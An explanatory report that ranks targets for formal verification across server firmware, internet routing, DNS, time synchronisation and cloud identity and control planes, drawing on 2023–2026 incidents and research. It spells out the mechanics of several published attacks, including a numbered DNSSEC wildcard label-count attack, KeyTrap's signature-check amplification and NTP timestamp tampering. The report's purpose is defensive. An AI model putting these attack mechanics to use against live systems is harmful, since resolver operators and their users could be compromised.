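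Quarkslab's inspection did not find every flaw in that code. In May 2026, Google's AI review system found another in the same network package, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is a wrong length calculation that dates from April 2008. An attacker who can reach a machine while it boots from the network can send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed-size area of memory. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). An attacker would need to know the target's exact firmware to do this, but not to crash the machine. Nobody has reported a real attack using the flaw.

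The history of this flaw is a strong argument for proof. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times and that auditors and fuzzing projects had examined it. A proof of memory safety would have failed at that calculation, and someone could have written its specification without knowing what the error messages were for.

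Some boot flaws can occur even in memory-safe code, so catching them requires a different specification. In another 2026 case, AMI's firmware had a logic error in how it removed the option to start a command shell, according to a supplier statement that CERT/CC published. Insyde believed that most of its customers were unaffected because they had left the shell out of the code allowed to run without a signature.

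### Management controllers under attack

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's software for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). The controller accepts some requests without a login if they seem to come from the server it manages, and the flaw let an outsider fake that origin. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in equipment from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, and said more than a dozen manufacturers were affected. It found about 1,000 possibly vulnerable controllers exposed to the internet. In June, the flaw became the first BMC vulnerability in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

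AMI had fixed a similar login bypass in 2023, but a new one with much the same effect appeared in the same area. The rule suggested earlier for firewalls, that no administrative function run before a successful login, would cover both bugs and any later variant.

In August 2026, researchers at runZero, a company that maps networks, disclosed over a dozen more flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Their scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. A month earlier, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands* (Plumb, 2026) reported more than 36,000 exposed controllers with a flaw known since 2013.

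### What researchers have proved

Published proofs mostly cover the first stages of booting, where the code is small. A 2,000-line boot program would take about ten person-months to verify without AI, according to the rough formula for proof effort.

Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2018), in *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers*, proved that the initial boot code in Amazon's data centres is memory-safe. They used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, which automated most of the proof. Their main work was adapting CBMC to boot code, which talks to devices by reading and writing particular memory addresses and relies on a separate file, the linker script, to set where each region of memory begins and ends. The team extended CBMC to extract that layout, and modelled devices as able to return any value, so the result holds whatever values devices return. A proof of this kind still assumes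 that the processor and compiler work correctly, and that no device overwrites the program's memory directly. It also doesn't show that the code rejects an unsigned program.

Measured boot has a fuller proof. In DICE, an industry standard for small devices, the hardware holds a secret unique to each device. The first program uses it to derive a new secret for the next stage:

next secret = f(device secret, hash of next program)

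It then locks the device secret until the next restart. If someone changes the firmware, the derived secret changes too, so the device can no longer prove to a server that it is running the approved version. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE\**, proved that their implementation follows the standard, is memory-safe and doesn't leak secrets through timing or the processor's cache. They wrote it in F*, the proof language behind EverParse, and saved effort by building on a verified cryptographic library. Their new code included a verified generator for the certificates that carry the measurements. On a real microcontroller, the verified version was about as small and fast as an unverified one. The proof assumes that the hardware locks the secret away. Like all measured boot, DICE reports bad firmware but doesn't stop it from running.

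Later projects have extended this work. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, the 2025 extension of EverParse, also generates verified code for the messages of a newer DICE standard. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) assumes less about the hardware. It verifies small devices that hold signing keys, from the application down to the processor's circuit design, including timing. The proof still assumes that the factory built the chip as designed, and it doesn't cover leaks through power use.

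None of these proofs covers a whole UEFI implementation or a BMC. But the method Anthropic and Theorem used on 123 C libraries in October looks well suited to EDK II's decoders and packet parsers. That method's proofs assume single-threaded, self-contained programs, and boot firmware is closer to this than most desktop software, although timers can interrupt it. Someone would first have to write good test harnesses and model the memory and devices that firmware uses.

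### The fix has to reach the machine

| Flaw | Time to a shared fix | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LogoFAIL | Suppliers had months of warning before publication in December 2023 | Fujitsu released updates for several servers while still investigating its client devices, as CERT/CC records |
| PixieFail | 102 days from report to private patches for seven of the nine flaws | Insyde had sent fixes to its customers by 8 January 2024, when Phoenix was about to report that it was still delivering them |
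| CVE-2024-54085 | AMI released patches on 11 March 2025 | HPE and Lenovo had updates within the month; CISA listed exploitation 106 days after AMI's patch |
| CVE-2026-97631 | About five months from Google's discovery to the EDK II fix on 15 October 2026 | HPE's first fixed versions came 27 days later; other makers' updates were still arriving in December |

The PixieFail correspondence shows what delays firmware fixes. Insyde asked for 30 more days because four sets of security teams had to act in turn. AMI reported that the head of TianoCore's security response had retired. Microsoft asked Quarkslab to wait until May 2024, nine months after the first report. Quarkslab objected that no supplier had committed to a release date and that users didn't know they were at risk. It published in January 2024, 166 days after the first report.

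Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix for the 2026 flaw could take months to reach deployed machines. Harper's *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (2026) reports that the flaw affects every major UEFI supplier and even Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II. Updates are arriving one machine model at a time, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix in the public source code, and ThreatRoundup counts three public repositories with reported exploit code.

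A verified replacement has to travel the same route. Suppose it would stop 80% of the likely attacks on a network-boot component over five years. Manufacturers take a year to ship it, and its share of installed machines then climbs steadily from zero to 60% over the other four. Average coverage is

(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.30) / 5 = 0.24

The share of risk removed is then 0.8 × 0.24, or about 0.19. A cloud company that controls its own firmware might reach 95% of its servers within six months. Its average coverage would be about 0.90, so the same proof would remove 0.72 of the risk, nearly four times as much.

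Slow updates also strengthen the case for proof before a product ships. An owner who installs one firmware update in five years gets fixes only for the bugs known at the time of that update. If the update contains verified parsers, it also protects against undiscovered memory errors in those parsers. Code in ROM may be impossible to fix later, so the proof has to come before the chip is made.

Attackers can also use old versions of a bootloader. The BlackLotus malware got past secure boot by bringing its own copy of an outdated Windows bootloader, which still had a valid signature. A verified bootloader doesn't prevent this attack until the machine stops accepting older versions.

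### Verify, replace or isolate

Isolation is the quickest option. Owners can turn off network boot where they don't use it, and restrict it elsewhere to a protected network. They can also put BMCs on a management network that only administrators can reach. Neither step requires a supplier's help or a proof, and the second would have kept outsiders away from all 86,000 exposed controllers. But an attacker who has taken over a server's operating system may be able to reach its BMC through the internal connection between the two. An attacker who compromised the BMC this way could then attack the others on the management network. CVE-2024-54085 was also exploitable through the internal connection.

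Verifying shared code costs much more and takes longer to help, but one proof can serve many manufacturers. This works best when they use the code unchanged, which is more common with EDK II's network package than with the logo decoders, since AMI, Insyde and Phoenix each needed a separate CVE entry for the LogoFAIL flaws in their decoders. A supplier that has modified the verified code needs to rerun the proof on its own version.

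Open firmware, such as coreboot for starting the machine or OpenBMC for managing it, lets owners remove features and make repairs without waiting for a supplier. However, it supports fewer machines, and anyone who adopts it takes on the testing. Open code is also not automatically safer. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical login-bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC. Open firmware helps verification because outsiders can prove things about the code and check that the shipped version matches it.

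Most owners should first isolate their server management controllers, then ask suppliers for verified components when they next buy servers. A company that designs its own servers can do both and also prove its firmware correct. It gets the most from proof because it controls the updates.

### Picking firmware targets

These criteria put the strongest candidates first:

1. Can anyone repair the code after the machine ships? If not, verify it before manufacture, starting with the signature check and everything that reads data before it.
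2. Does it handle data from outsiders before any login or signature check? Network-boot packets and BMC login requests meet this test. A logo decoder meets it only if someone can change the logo.
3. Would turning the feature off do the job? Fixing the logo at the factory is cheaper than verifying five image decoders.
4. Do many products contain the same code, with few changes? Compare the shipped versions before counting them as one target.
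5. Has a manufacturer agreed to ship the verified version, by a stated date, and to block older ones?
6. Can the team state the property and separate the code from the rest? Memory safety suits packet parsers. For a BMC, the login rule matters more, and the code that enforces it should be small enough to prove on its own.

The ROM code and its signature check are the first things to verify in a new server design. For machines already in use, EDK II's network-boot parsers are the best shared code to verify, followed by the login code in widely used baseboard management controller (BMC) software.

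## Internet routing, naming and time

A firmware flaw endangers the machines that contain it, but a flaw in the software that routes internet traffic, looks up names or sets clocks can also harm people who have never installed that software, because almost every connected machine relies on copies that other people run.

### What the three systems do

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) finds paths between the networks that make up the internet. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, each adding its own network number to the path.

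The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into addresses. A program called a resolver queries one server after another, starting with a root server, until it reaches the authoritative server, which holds the records for that name. The resolver then caches the answer for a while. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) sets a computer's clock by exchanging messages with a time server.

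A laptop fetching a software update looks up the update server's name, sends packets along routes that BGP found, and uses its clock to check that the server's certificate hasn't expired. If the update is signed, an attacker who diverts the laptop's traffic can't substitute a fake update, but can still withhold a security fix. Certificates also depend on naming and routing, because the authorities that issue them use the network to check that an applicant controls a domain. An attacker who diverts that check can get a genuine certificate for someone else's site.

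These systems have three kinds of weakness, and each needs a different treatment:

| Weakness | Example | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in the protocol | BGP accepts announcements without checking them | Change the standard, and check a mathematical model of it |
| A flaw in a program | A resolver writes outside its memory when it reads a malformed answer | Rewrite or prove the code |
| A mistake in configuration | An operator publishes the wrong signing key | Check each change before it goes live |

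### Signing the origin of a route

If network 64501 announces addresses that belong to network 64500, other networks may accept the announcement and send the traffic to 64501. The main defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it and the smallest piece of the block that network may announce separately. Other networks compare each announcement with these records. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it conflicts with one, and "not found" if no record covers it. Networks that filter routes drop invalid announcements and accept the rest.

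*Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that 60.3% of routes were valid, 37.7% were not found and 2.0% were invalid in early 2026. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* gives a higher figure for the middle of the year. But the records help only where networks act on them by filtering out invalid routes. APNIC's measure of filtering was 26.6% worldwide, 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet because several of the largest networks filter them.

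RPKI checks only the origin of a route, so network 64501 can announce a false path that ends in 64500, the legitimate origin, and still pass the check. A newer record, ASPA, lists a network's providers so that others can spot impossible paths. Only about 0.5% of networks had one at the start of 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

### Flaws in routing software

Routers have to parse BGP messages, and the code that does this in FRRouting, an open-source routing program, had two flaws in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-37459* describes an integer underflow, the same kind of error as the faulty subtraction in PixieFail, and its *CVE-2026-37460* describes a missing input check. An attacker could use either flaw to disrupt a router by sending it a crafted message, without logging in.

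Networks that filter routes also need a validator, which downloads more than 400,000 signed files from about 100 repositories, checks them and sends the results to the routers. Many of these files come from strangers. *The CURE to Vulnerabilities in RPKI Validation* (2023) reported 18 vulnerabilities across all the popular validators. Some of these vulnerabilities could make routers accept false routes.

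*The Fault in Our Drafts* (Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared how the three leading validators handled about 20 million generated objects. It found 61 inconsistencies and traced 23 of them to the standards, which span some 50 documents. For example, the standards don't specify what to do with a network number outside the normal range. When the team encoded one as the single byte 0xFF, two validators read it as −1 and rejected the record, while the third, FORT, read it as 255 and accepted it. An earlier disagreement over whether a certificate could include an organisation's name had led FORT to treat more than 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks as unprotected.

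Jacobsen and colleagues argue that formal verification doesn't suit RPKI as a whole, because the system has too many interacting parts and a formal model could leave out the vague passages that cause trouble. This objection applies less to verifying one validator's parser. Somebody would have to decide what 0xFF means to write the parser's specification, and the other validators could then adopt the same rule.

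### KeyTrap and flaws in the DNS standards

DNSSEC, an extension to DNS, adds signatures to answers so that resolvers can detect forgeries. Each signature identifies its key by a short number, and several keys can share that number. The standard told resolvers to keep trying until some combination worked, so that one faulty key wouldn't make a whole domain disappear. The work could therefore grow as

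signature checks = matching keys × signatures

An attacker who runs a domain could publish 100 keys with the same number and 100 bad signatures, so that one response would force the resolver to make 10,000 checks. *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (2024) calls this attack KeyTrap. A single packet increased the resolver's processor instructions two-million-fold and stalled some resolvers for up to 16 hours.

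A resolver proven to follow the standard exactly would have had this flaw. A specification also has to limit how much work the resolver does, for instance by requiring it to give up on a response after a fixed number of signature checks.

Formal analysis can also find flaws in a standard. Zhang, Bertino and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, modelled ten DNSSEC documents together and tested 23 security properties. Six failed, three of them because of attacks that were already known. The most serious new attack involves wildcards, records that answer for every name under a domain. Each signature states how many labels, the parts between the dots, the signed name had. The attack works like this:

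1. The owner of attacker.test signs an answer and sets the label count to 1.
2. The resolver concludes that the answer came from the wildcard \*.test. The signature is valid, so it stores the answer, although the attacker has no authority over .test.
3. Someone looks up another name that doesn't exist under .test. A resolver that reuses stored wildcards to save time can return the attacker's address and mark it as authenticated.

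The standard lacked one condition:

labels stated in the signature ≥ labels in the signer's name

Here the signer's name has two labels but the signature's label count is one, so a resolver that made this check would reject the signature. BIND, Unbound, Knot Resolver and PowerDNS all lacked the check, though Unbound blocked the basic attack at a later step. All four have released fixes.

The attack's reach was limited because only 51 of 1,438 top-level domains gave suitable signed proofs that a name doesn't exist. In a scan of public resolvers, 3,742 of the 62,618 that checked signatures reused records in the way the attack required. The study can't show that the standards are now free of such flaws. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that an earlier formal analysis had proved DNSSEC secure before other researchers found a way to bypass it.

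### Checking records before they go live

In May 2026, a mistake in the published keys for .de, Germany's top-level domain, made about two-thirds of the domain unavailable to many resolvers for three hours. The resolvers correctly rejected the answers, so verifying their code would not have prevented the outage. Mistakes in DNS automation have also caused large cloud outages.

GRoot, an early checker for DNS configurations, groups all possible queries that are resolved the same way, so it can check one query from each group for problems such as aliases that point to each other in a loop. *Janus* (2025) speeds up such checks by reusing earlier results when a configuration changes.

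*Declarative DNS* (Linker, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such checkers look only for predefined kinds of error and ignore DNSSEC. Its tool, DecDNS, compares the old and new configurations and reports every query that would get an answer under only one of them. Changing signing keys shouldn't affect which queries get answers, so any difference points to a mistake.

One DecDNS example moves every name under "short" to an alias with a 63-character label. This harmless-looking change breaks any name longer than 197 bytes, because the new label adds 58 bytes and DNS names can be at most 255 bytes long. DecDNS reports the problem without a rule about long names. It can't check whether an address is the right one, and it misses errors already in the old configuration.

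Alibaba Cloud has also verified an authoritative DNS server that it runs in production. *Reachability Analysis of the Domain Name System* (2024) describes its framework, DNS-V (SOSP 2023), which divides the code into layers and checks each one by symbolic execution, running the program on symbols that stand for many possible values at once. An authoritative server answers from records its owner supplied. A resolver is harder to verify because it must process answers from strangers' servers and decide what to cache. No widely used resolver seems to have a comparable proof.

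### The 2026 wave of resolver flaws

AI tools have made the lack of verified resolvers a more urgent problem. BIND, one of the oldest DNS programs, averaged six or seven published vulnerabilities a year over 26 years. In 2026 it had at least 27. Its maintainer, the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), announced four in March (Křížek, *ISC has disclosed four vulnerabilities in BIND 9*, 2026) and six in May (Kępień, *ISC has disclosed six vulnerabilities in BIND 9*, 2026). Nine more followed in July (Kępień, 2026) and eight in September, according to the database run by CIRCL.

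ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) attributes the rise to language models, which ISC and outside researchers use to search the code. It is unclear how many of the 27 flaws AI found. Reports were arriving at more than ten times the historic rate, and ISC postponed its next stable version until at least the end of the year. Most reports are wrong. ISC had confirmed eight of 150 reports from one bounty programme and dismissed 134 by April, according to its *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (2026). Any project to verify BIND would need time from the same small team that handles these reports.

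Six serious flaws in dnsmasq, a small DNS program common in home routers, also became public in May. One was a buffer overflow that let an attacker plant false addresses in the cache. CERT/CC credits four people with reporting it. Simon Kelley, who maintains dnsmasq, described a "revolution in AI-based security research" in an announcement (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation*). He concluded that attackers must be finding the same bugs, so keeping them secret for long while suppliers prepare patches achieves little.

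NLnet Labs' *Unbound 1.25.1 released* (2026) lists fixes for 11 more flaws that month. According to FreeBSD, the worst might have let an attacker run code while Unbound was checking DNSSEC signatures. Two of the dnsmasq flaws were also in DNSSEC validation. DNSSEC validation detects forged answers, but it also lets attackers send the resolver more complicated input, so a resolver proof should cover it along with the basic packet parser.

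### Attacks on clocks

An NTP exchange produces four times. The client notes when it sends a request (t₁), the server notes when the request arrives (t₂) and when it replies (t₃), and the client notes when the reply arrives (t₄). The client then calculates

clock error = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

round trip = (t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)

If the times are 0, 120, 121 and 41 milliseconds, the client's clock is 100 milliseconds slow and the messages spent 40 milliseconds in transit.

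Most NTP traffic has no authentication, so an attacker between the client and the server can change the server's timestamps, t₂ and t₃. Setting the client's clock back can make an expired certificate look valid, which helps an attacker who has stolen the certificate's private key. If the attacker sets the clock far enough forward, every valid certificate looks expired, which can stop the machine from getting updates. Many clients refuse large jumps while running but accept them at start-up, so an attacker may have to wait for a restart.

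Network Time Security (NTS) lets the client and server agree on keys, so that the client can detect a forged reply. It doesn't stop an attacker from delaying a genuine one. A delay of 400 milliseconds raises t₄ by 400 milliseconds and shifts the calculated error by 200. The client can limit the damage by ignoring slow replies. NTS is also harder to use on a device that starts without the date, because the device needs the approximate time to check the time server's certificate.

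Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Open infrastructure software in the public interest* describes NTP as "generally used completely unprotected". The foundation launched sectime.org, a public pool of NTS servers, in November 2026, according to its *Blog posts for \`time synchronization\`*.

The foundation also maintains ntpd-rs, a time client and server written in Rust. The most popular NTP programs are written in C, and the project began in 2022 to provide a memory-safe alternative, according to Prossimo's *Network Time Protocol (NTP)*. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to a large share of the world's websites, has used ntpd-rs in production since June 2024, according to *ntpd-rs* (2026). *Ubuntu to adopt ntpd-rs as the default time synchronization client and server* (Jonkers, 2026) announced that upcoming versions of Ubuntu would include it by default. Because ntpd-rs supports NTS, switching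 to it can address both memory errors and forged replies. It has had a security audit but has no proof of correctness.

### Diversity or one verified program

Jacobsen and colleagues cite measurements that give Routinator 72% of validator installations, rpki-client 21% and FORT 5%. A standard way to express such concentration is the effective number of programs, which is the number of equally popular programs that would be just as concentrated:

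1 / (0.72² + 0.21² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.8

There are three main validators, but the market is slightly more concentrated than if two validators split it evenly. Shares are harder to measure for resolvers, because most accept queries only from their own network, and one large public resolver may serve millions of people.

Software diversity helps because a flaw in one program leaves the others working. Only FORT misread the network number, and Unbound blocked an attack that succeeded against other resolvers. But diversity doesn't help when every program follows the same faulty standard, as with KeyTrap. It also divides maintainers among several projects, and in RPKI, disagreements between programs are themselves a problem.

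A toy model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the standard has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, which would affect everyone. Each unverified program independently has a 20% chance of a serious flaw of its own, and a verified one has a 2% chance because its trusted base could be wrong. If there are two programs, each has half the users.

| Programs in use | Chance that everyone is affected | Average share of users affected |
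| --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary | 28% | 28% |
| Two ordinary | 14% | 28% |
| One verified | 12% | 12% |
| One verified, one ordinary | 10% | 20% |

Adding a second ordinary program halves the chance of total failure but doesn't reduce the average harm. A single verified program does better than the pair on both measures, but it loses its advantage on total failure if its chance of a flaw is above 4% (0.2²). Once the code is verified, most of the remaining risk comes from the standard, so a team that can afford a verified resolver should also pay for a formal analysis of that standard.

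Most users would be better off with one verified program. A national internet provider or top-level domain operator has more reason to run a second, independent program as well, because a total failure there does much more harm than many small ones. It can also test the second program against the verified one.

### Ranking the targets

The table applies the ranking rule to six jobs, with invented numbers. For configuration, "chance" means the chance of a harmful mistake, since no attacker is needed.

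| Job | Chance over five years | Loss | Share removed | Person-months | Priority, per person-month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prove a resolver's packet parser and DNSSEC validation | 40% | $500 million | 30% | 40 | $1.5 million |
| Move a large organisation to ntpd-rs with NTS | 5% | $200 million | 60% | 5 | $1.2 million |
| Check every change to a top-level domain | 10% | $200 million | 50% | 10 | $1.0 million |
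| Prove a router's BGP message parser | 15% | $400 million | 40% | 40 | $0.6 million |
| Prove an RPKI validator's parsers | 10% | $200 million | 50% | 30 | $0.33 million |
| Prove dnsmasq's parsers for existing home routers | 40% | $300 million | 10% | 40 | $0.3 million |

The top three are effectively tied, given how uncertain the inputs are. They need different people, so they can be done at the same time. The resolver is the best use of proof experts because it reads strangers' data without any login, and one false answer can reach everyone who shares its cache. The proof has to cover the limit on signature checks, or it would not rule out KeyTrap-style attacks. The time client and the configuration checks rank high mainly because they need little effort and no new proofs.

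A router's BGP parser comes next. BGP messages are made of fields and lengths, which suits a generated parser, but owners of commercial routers have to wait for the manufacturer to adopt one. The RPKI validator ranks lower because routers normally keep working if it fails, treating routes as "not found" and accepting them. An attacker who crashes a validator therefore still has to carry out a hijack to do much harm. Updating is also a problem for validators. *SoK* (2024) found that every vulnerable copy of Routinator and FORT in its survey was an outdated version for which a fix already existed.

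Dnsmasq scores low because most of the routers running it will never receive the new code. For a manufacturer putting verified parsers into its next model, the share removed might be 60% instead of 10%. With the other numbers unchanged, the priority would be $1.8 million per person-month, the highest of the six.

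## Cloud control planes and identity systems

A cloud's control plane creates, configures and authorises everything else in the cloud. The same programs handle requests from all of the provider's customers, so a flaw in them can affect every customer, just as a faulty DNS resolver can give wrong answers to everyone who shares it.

### From login to running machine

Suppose an engineer at a hospital asks a cloud provider to start a virtual machine. The request passes through three stages:

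1. Authentication establishes who is asking. The engineer logs in to an identity service, which issues a token. The token names the engineer and the hospital's tenant (one customer's separate area of the cloud), and the identity service signs it with a secret key.
2. Authorisation decides whether this person may do this. An engine compares the request with policies that the hospital wrote.
3. Control-plane programs then carry out the request. They choose a physical server, start the machine, connect it to the network and update the databases that other programs rely on.

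A service should accept a token only if the right identity service signed it, the token names the tenant whose data the request concerns, and neither the token nor the signing key has expired. These checks take few lines of code, but they may be all that stops one customer from accessing another's data.

A proof of memory safety would not reveal a missing check, which, like the command injection described earlier, is not a memory error. *No Room for Bugs* (Joseph Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once".

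### A stolen key and a missing check

In May and June 2023, a group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group could forge tokens because it had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts.

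The forged tokens should have failed on government mailboxes, because organisations' accounts use different keys. But in 2018 Microsoft had begun publishing the details of both kinds of key in one place. It also supplied a library that checked a token's signature but left each application to check that the key was of the right kind. The mail system's developers assumed that the library did both, as Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains. The missing property was

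token accepted ⇒ issuer of its key = identity service for that account

Any attempt to prove this about the mail system would have failed and exposed the gap. Fixing the gap and completing the proof would have protected the organisations' mailboxes, but not consumer accounts, because the stolen key was valid for those.

A limit on the age of keys might have protected both. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. A validator that rejected keys more than two years old would have blocked the key. It would also have locked out every consumer if nobody had issued a new key in time, so replacement has to be automated first.

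No proof about the validator could have prevented the theft of the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still doesn't know how the group got it. The company first suggested that the key came from a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, but later admitted it had found no dump containing the key.

### Tokens that crossed tenants

In July 2025, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a worse flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations (dirkjanm, *One Token to rule them all*). An attacker could use a token from a test tenant to impersonate any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any other tenant. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

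Microsoft's own services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. An old programming interface, the Azure AD Graph API, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. The property that would have prevented the flaw is

request accepted ⇒ tenant that issued the token = tenant whose data it reaches

The proof would have had to cover the old interface. If Microsoft had verified only its replacement, the flaw would have remained.

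Even with the tenant check in place, a leaked Actor token could have exposed everything in its own tenant. The tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and they bypassed the access rules that customers had set. Microsoft kept no log of issuing them. Preventing exposure within a tenant required a different design. Microsoft fixed the missing check within three days of Mollema's report and later restricted the tokens. It found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw.

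### A race between two programs

The October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, involved no attacker. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, and AWS updates its DNS records automatically. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the database's current addresses. Three copies of another, the Enactor, apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong, here with invented plan numbers:

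1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the current plan, 99, and starts applying it. Then it runs into long delays.
2. Enactor B applies plan 110 everywhere and starts deleting old plans.
3. Enactor A reaches the main address for the Northern Virginia region and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. Its check is now out of date.
4. Enactor B deletes plan 100 because it is so old. This removes every address for DynamoDB in the region and leaves the records in a state that no Enactor can repair.

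Engineers restored the records in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half. Running virtual machines stayed up, but AWS couldn't start new ones because the program that manages its physical servers needed DynamoDB to renew its lease on each server. When the database came back, so many leases needed renewal at once that they timed out before the program could finish. Sign-in and the service that issues temporary credentials also failed for part of the time. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services.

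Either of two properties would have prevented the initial failure, if it held for every order of events:

- An older plan never replaces a newer one.
- Clean-up never deletes a plan that is in use.

The second property would have left DynamoDB with old addresses, most of which probably still worked. Neither property covers the slow recovery. To cover it, AWS would have needed to show that the server manager always catches up after an interruption, which depends on how many servers are waiting and how long each renewal takes.

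### Checking every order of events

Tests rarely find such races. Two programs that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.6 trillion. TLA+, a language for describing designs, lets engineers write down a system's states and the steps between them. A model checker then explores every state the design can reach. Many orders of steps lead to the same state, so the checker doesn't have to try each order separately.

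Amazon's engineers have used TLA+ since 2011. They reported in 2015 that a model of how DynamoDB copies data had exposed a bug that took at least 35 steps to trigger. But a model covers only what engineers put into it, and the 2025 race was in the automation around the database. A model must also include enough programs to reproduce the race. Craig Howard (2025), in the talk *AWS re:Invent 2025*, said the race involved three Enactors, although AWS's summary explains it with two.

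AI has made such models much less work to write. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny of Anthropic used Claude Opus 5.5 to model one of the company's software kits in Lean and TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. This doesn't show that the code is now correct, since it may do things that the model leaves out. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) addresses that gap with trace validation, which compares recorded runs of the real software with the model. It applied AI and TLA+ to two libraries that keep copies of data on several servers in agreement. One is from etcd, the database where Kubernetes, the widely used system for running software across many machines, keeps its records.

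Anvil, a research framework published in 2024, goes further and proves the code itself. It deals with Kubernetes controllers, programs that repeatedly compare the state an administrator asked for with the actual state and act on any difference. Anvil's developers wrote three controllers in Rust and proved that if the requested state stops changing, the system eventually reaches it and stays there:

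always (requested = d) ⇒ eventually always (actual = d)

A controller that did nothing would break no safety rule but would fail this test. AWS's Enactors would also have failed it, because they could not apply any new plan after the deletion. The Anvil proofs assume that crashes and network faults eventually stop and that the researchers described the rest of Kubernetes accurately.

### Proving who may do what

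Amazon has two kinds of proof about permissions. Its Zelkova tool checks the policies that customers write. It translates policies into logical formulas and asks a solver a question such as

Is there a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies?

Suppose the old policy lets auditors read the payroll, and somebody changes it to let everyone except contractors read it. The solver can find a case the person who wrote the change overlooked, such as a stranger with no connection to the company. It covers all possible requests without trying them one by one. Amazon uses Zelkova in IAM Access Analyzer, which warns customers about risky policies, and in S3 Block Public Access, which keeps stored files private.

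The other kind of proof concerns the engine that applies the policies. An application that uses the policy language Cedar can delegate its access decisions to such an engine, which Torlak (2024) argues makes the rules easier to write, audit and maintain. *Cedar* describes how the language's developers proved security properties about a simple model of the engine. The proofs don't cover the Rust code that actually runs, so the developers relied on millions of random tests to check that it agreed with the model. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) reports that this process exposed dozens of bugs in both the model and the code.

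AWS wanted a stronger connection for its main authorisation engine, which protects more than 200 services and makes a billion decisions a second. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how they replaced it over four years:

1. They worked out a specification from the old Java code and its documentation, and proved 52 expected properties of it. One is that if any policy forbids a request, the engine refuses it, whatever the other policies allow.
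2. They wrote a new engine in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, and proved that it gives the same answer as the specification for every request. The engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny code, with 11,570 lines of specification and proof.
3. They translated it into readable Java, so that engineers who didn't know Dafny could review it. The translator has no proof, so the team tested it heavily.
4. They ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, starting with 0.1% of them and rising to all of them. This revealed seven mismatches, all because the specification was inaccurate or incomplete. For example, it had dropped the milliseconds from times, which occasionally changed the answer.

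The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests before the switch in 2024. That is only about 12 days of traffic. If 10¹⁵ random trials produce no mismatch, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10¹⁵, with 95% confidence. At a billion requests a second, this would allow

(3 / 10¹⁵) × 10⁹ × 86,400 ≈ 0.26 mismatches a day

or one every four days. Tests on this scale therefore left room for rare errors, and AWS ran the old engine in the background for another month to look for them. It found none. The new engine was also about three times faster, partly because the team could try an optimisation and prove that it didn't change any decision.

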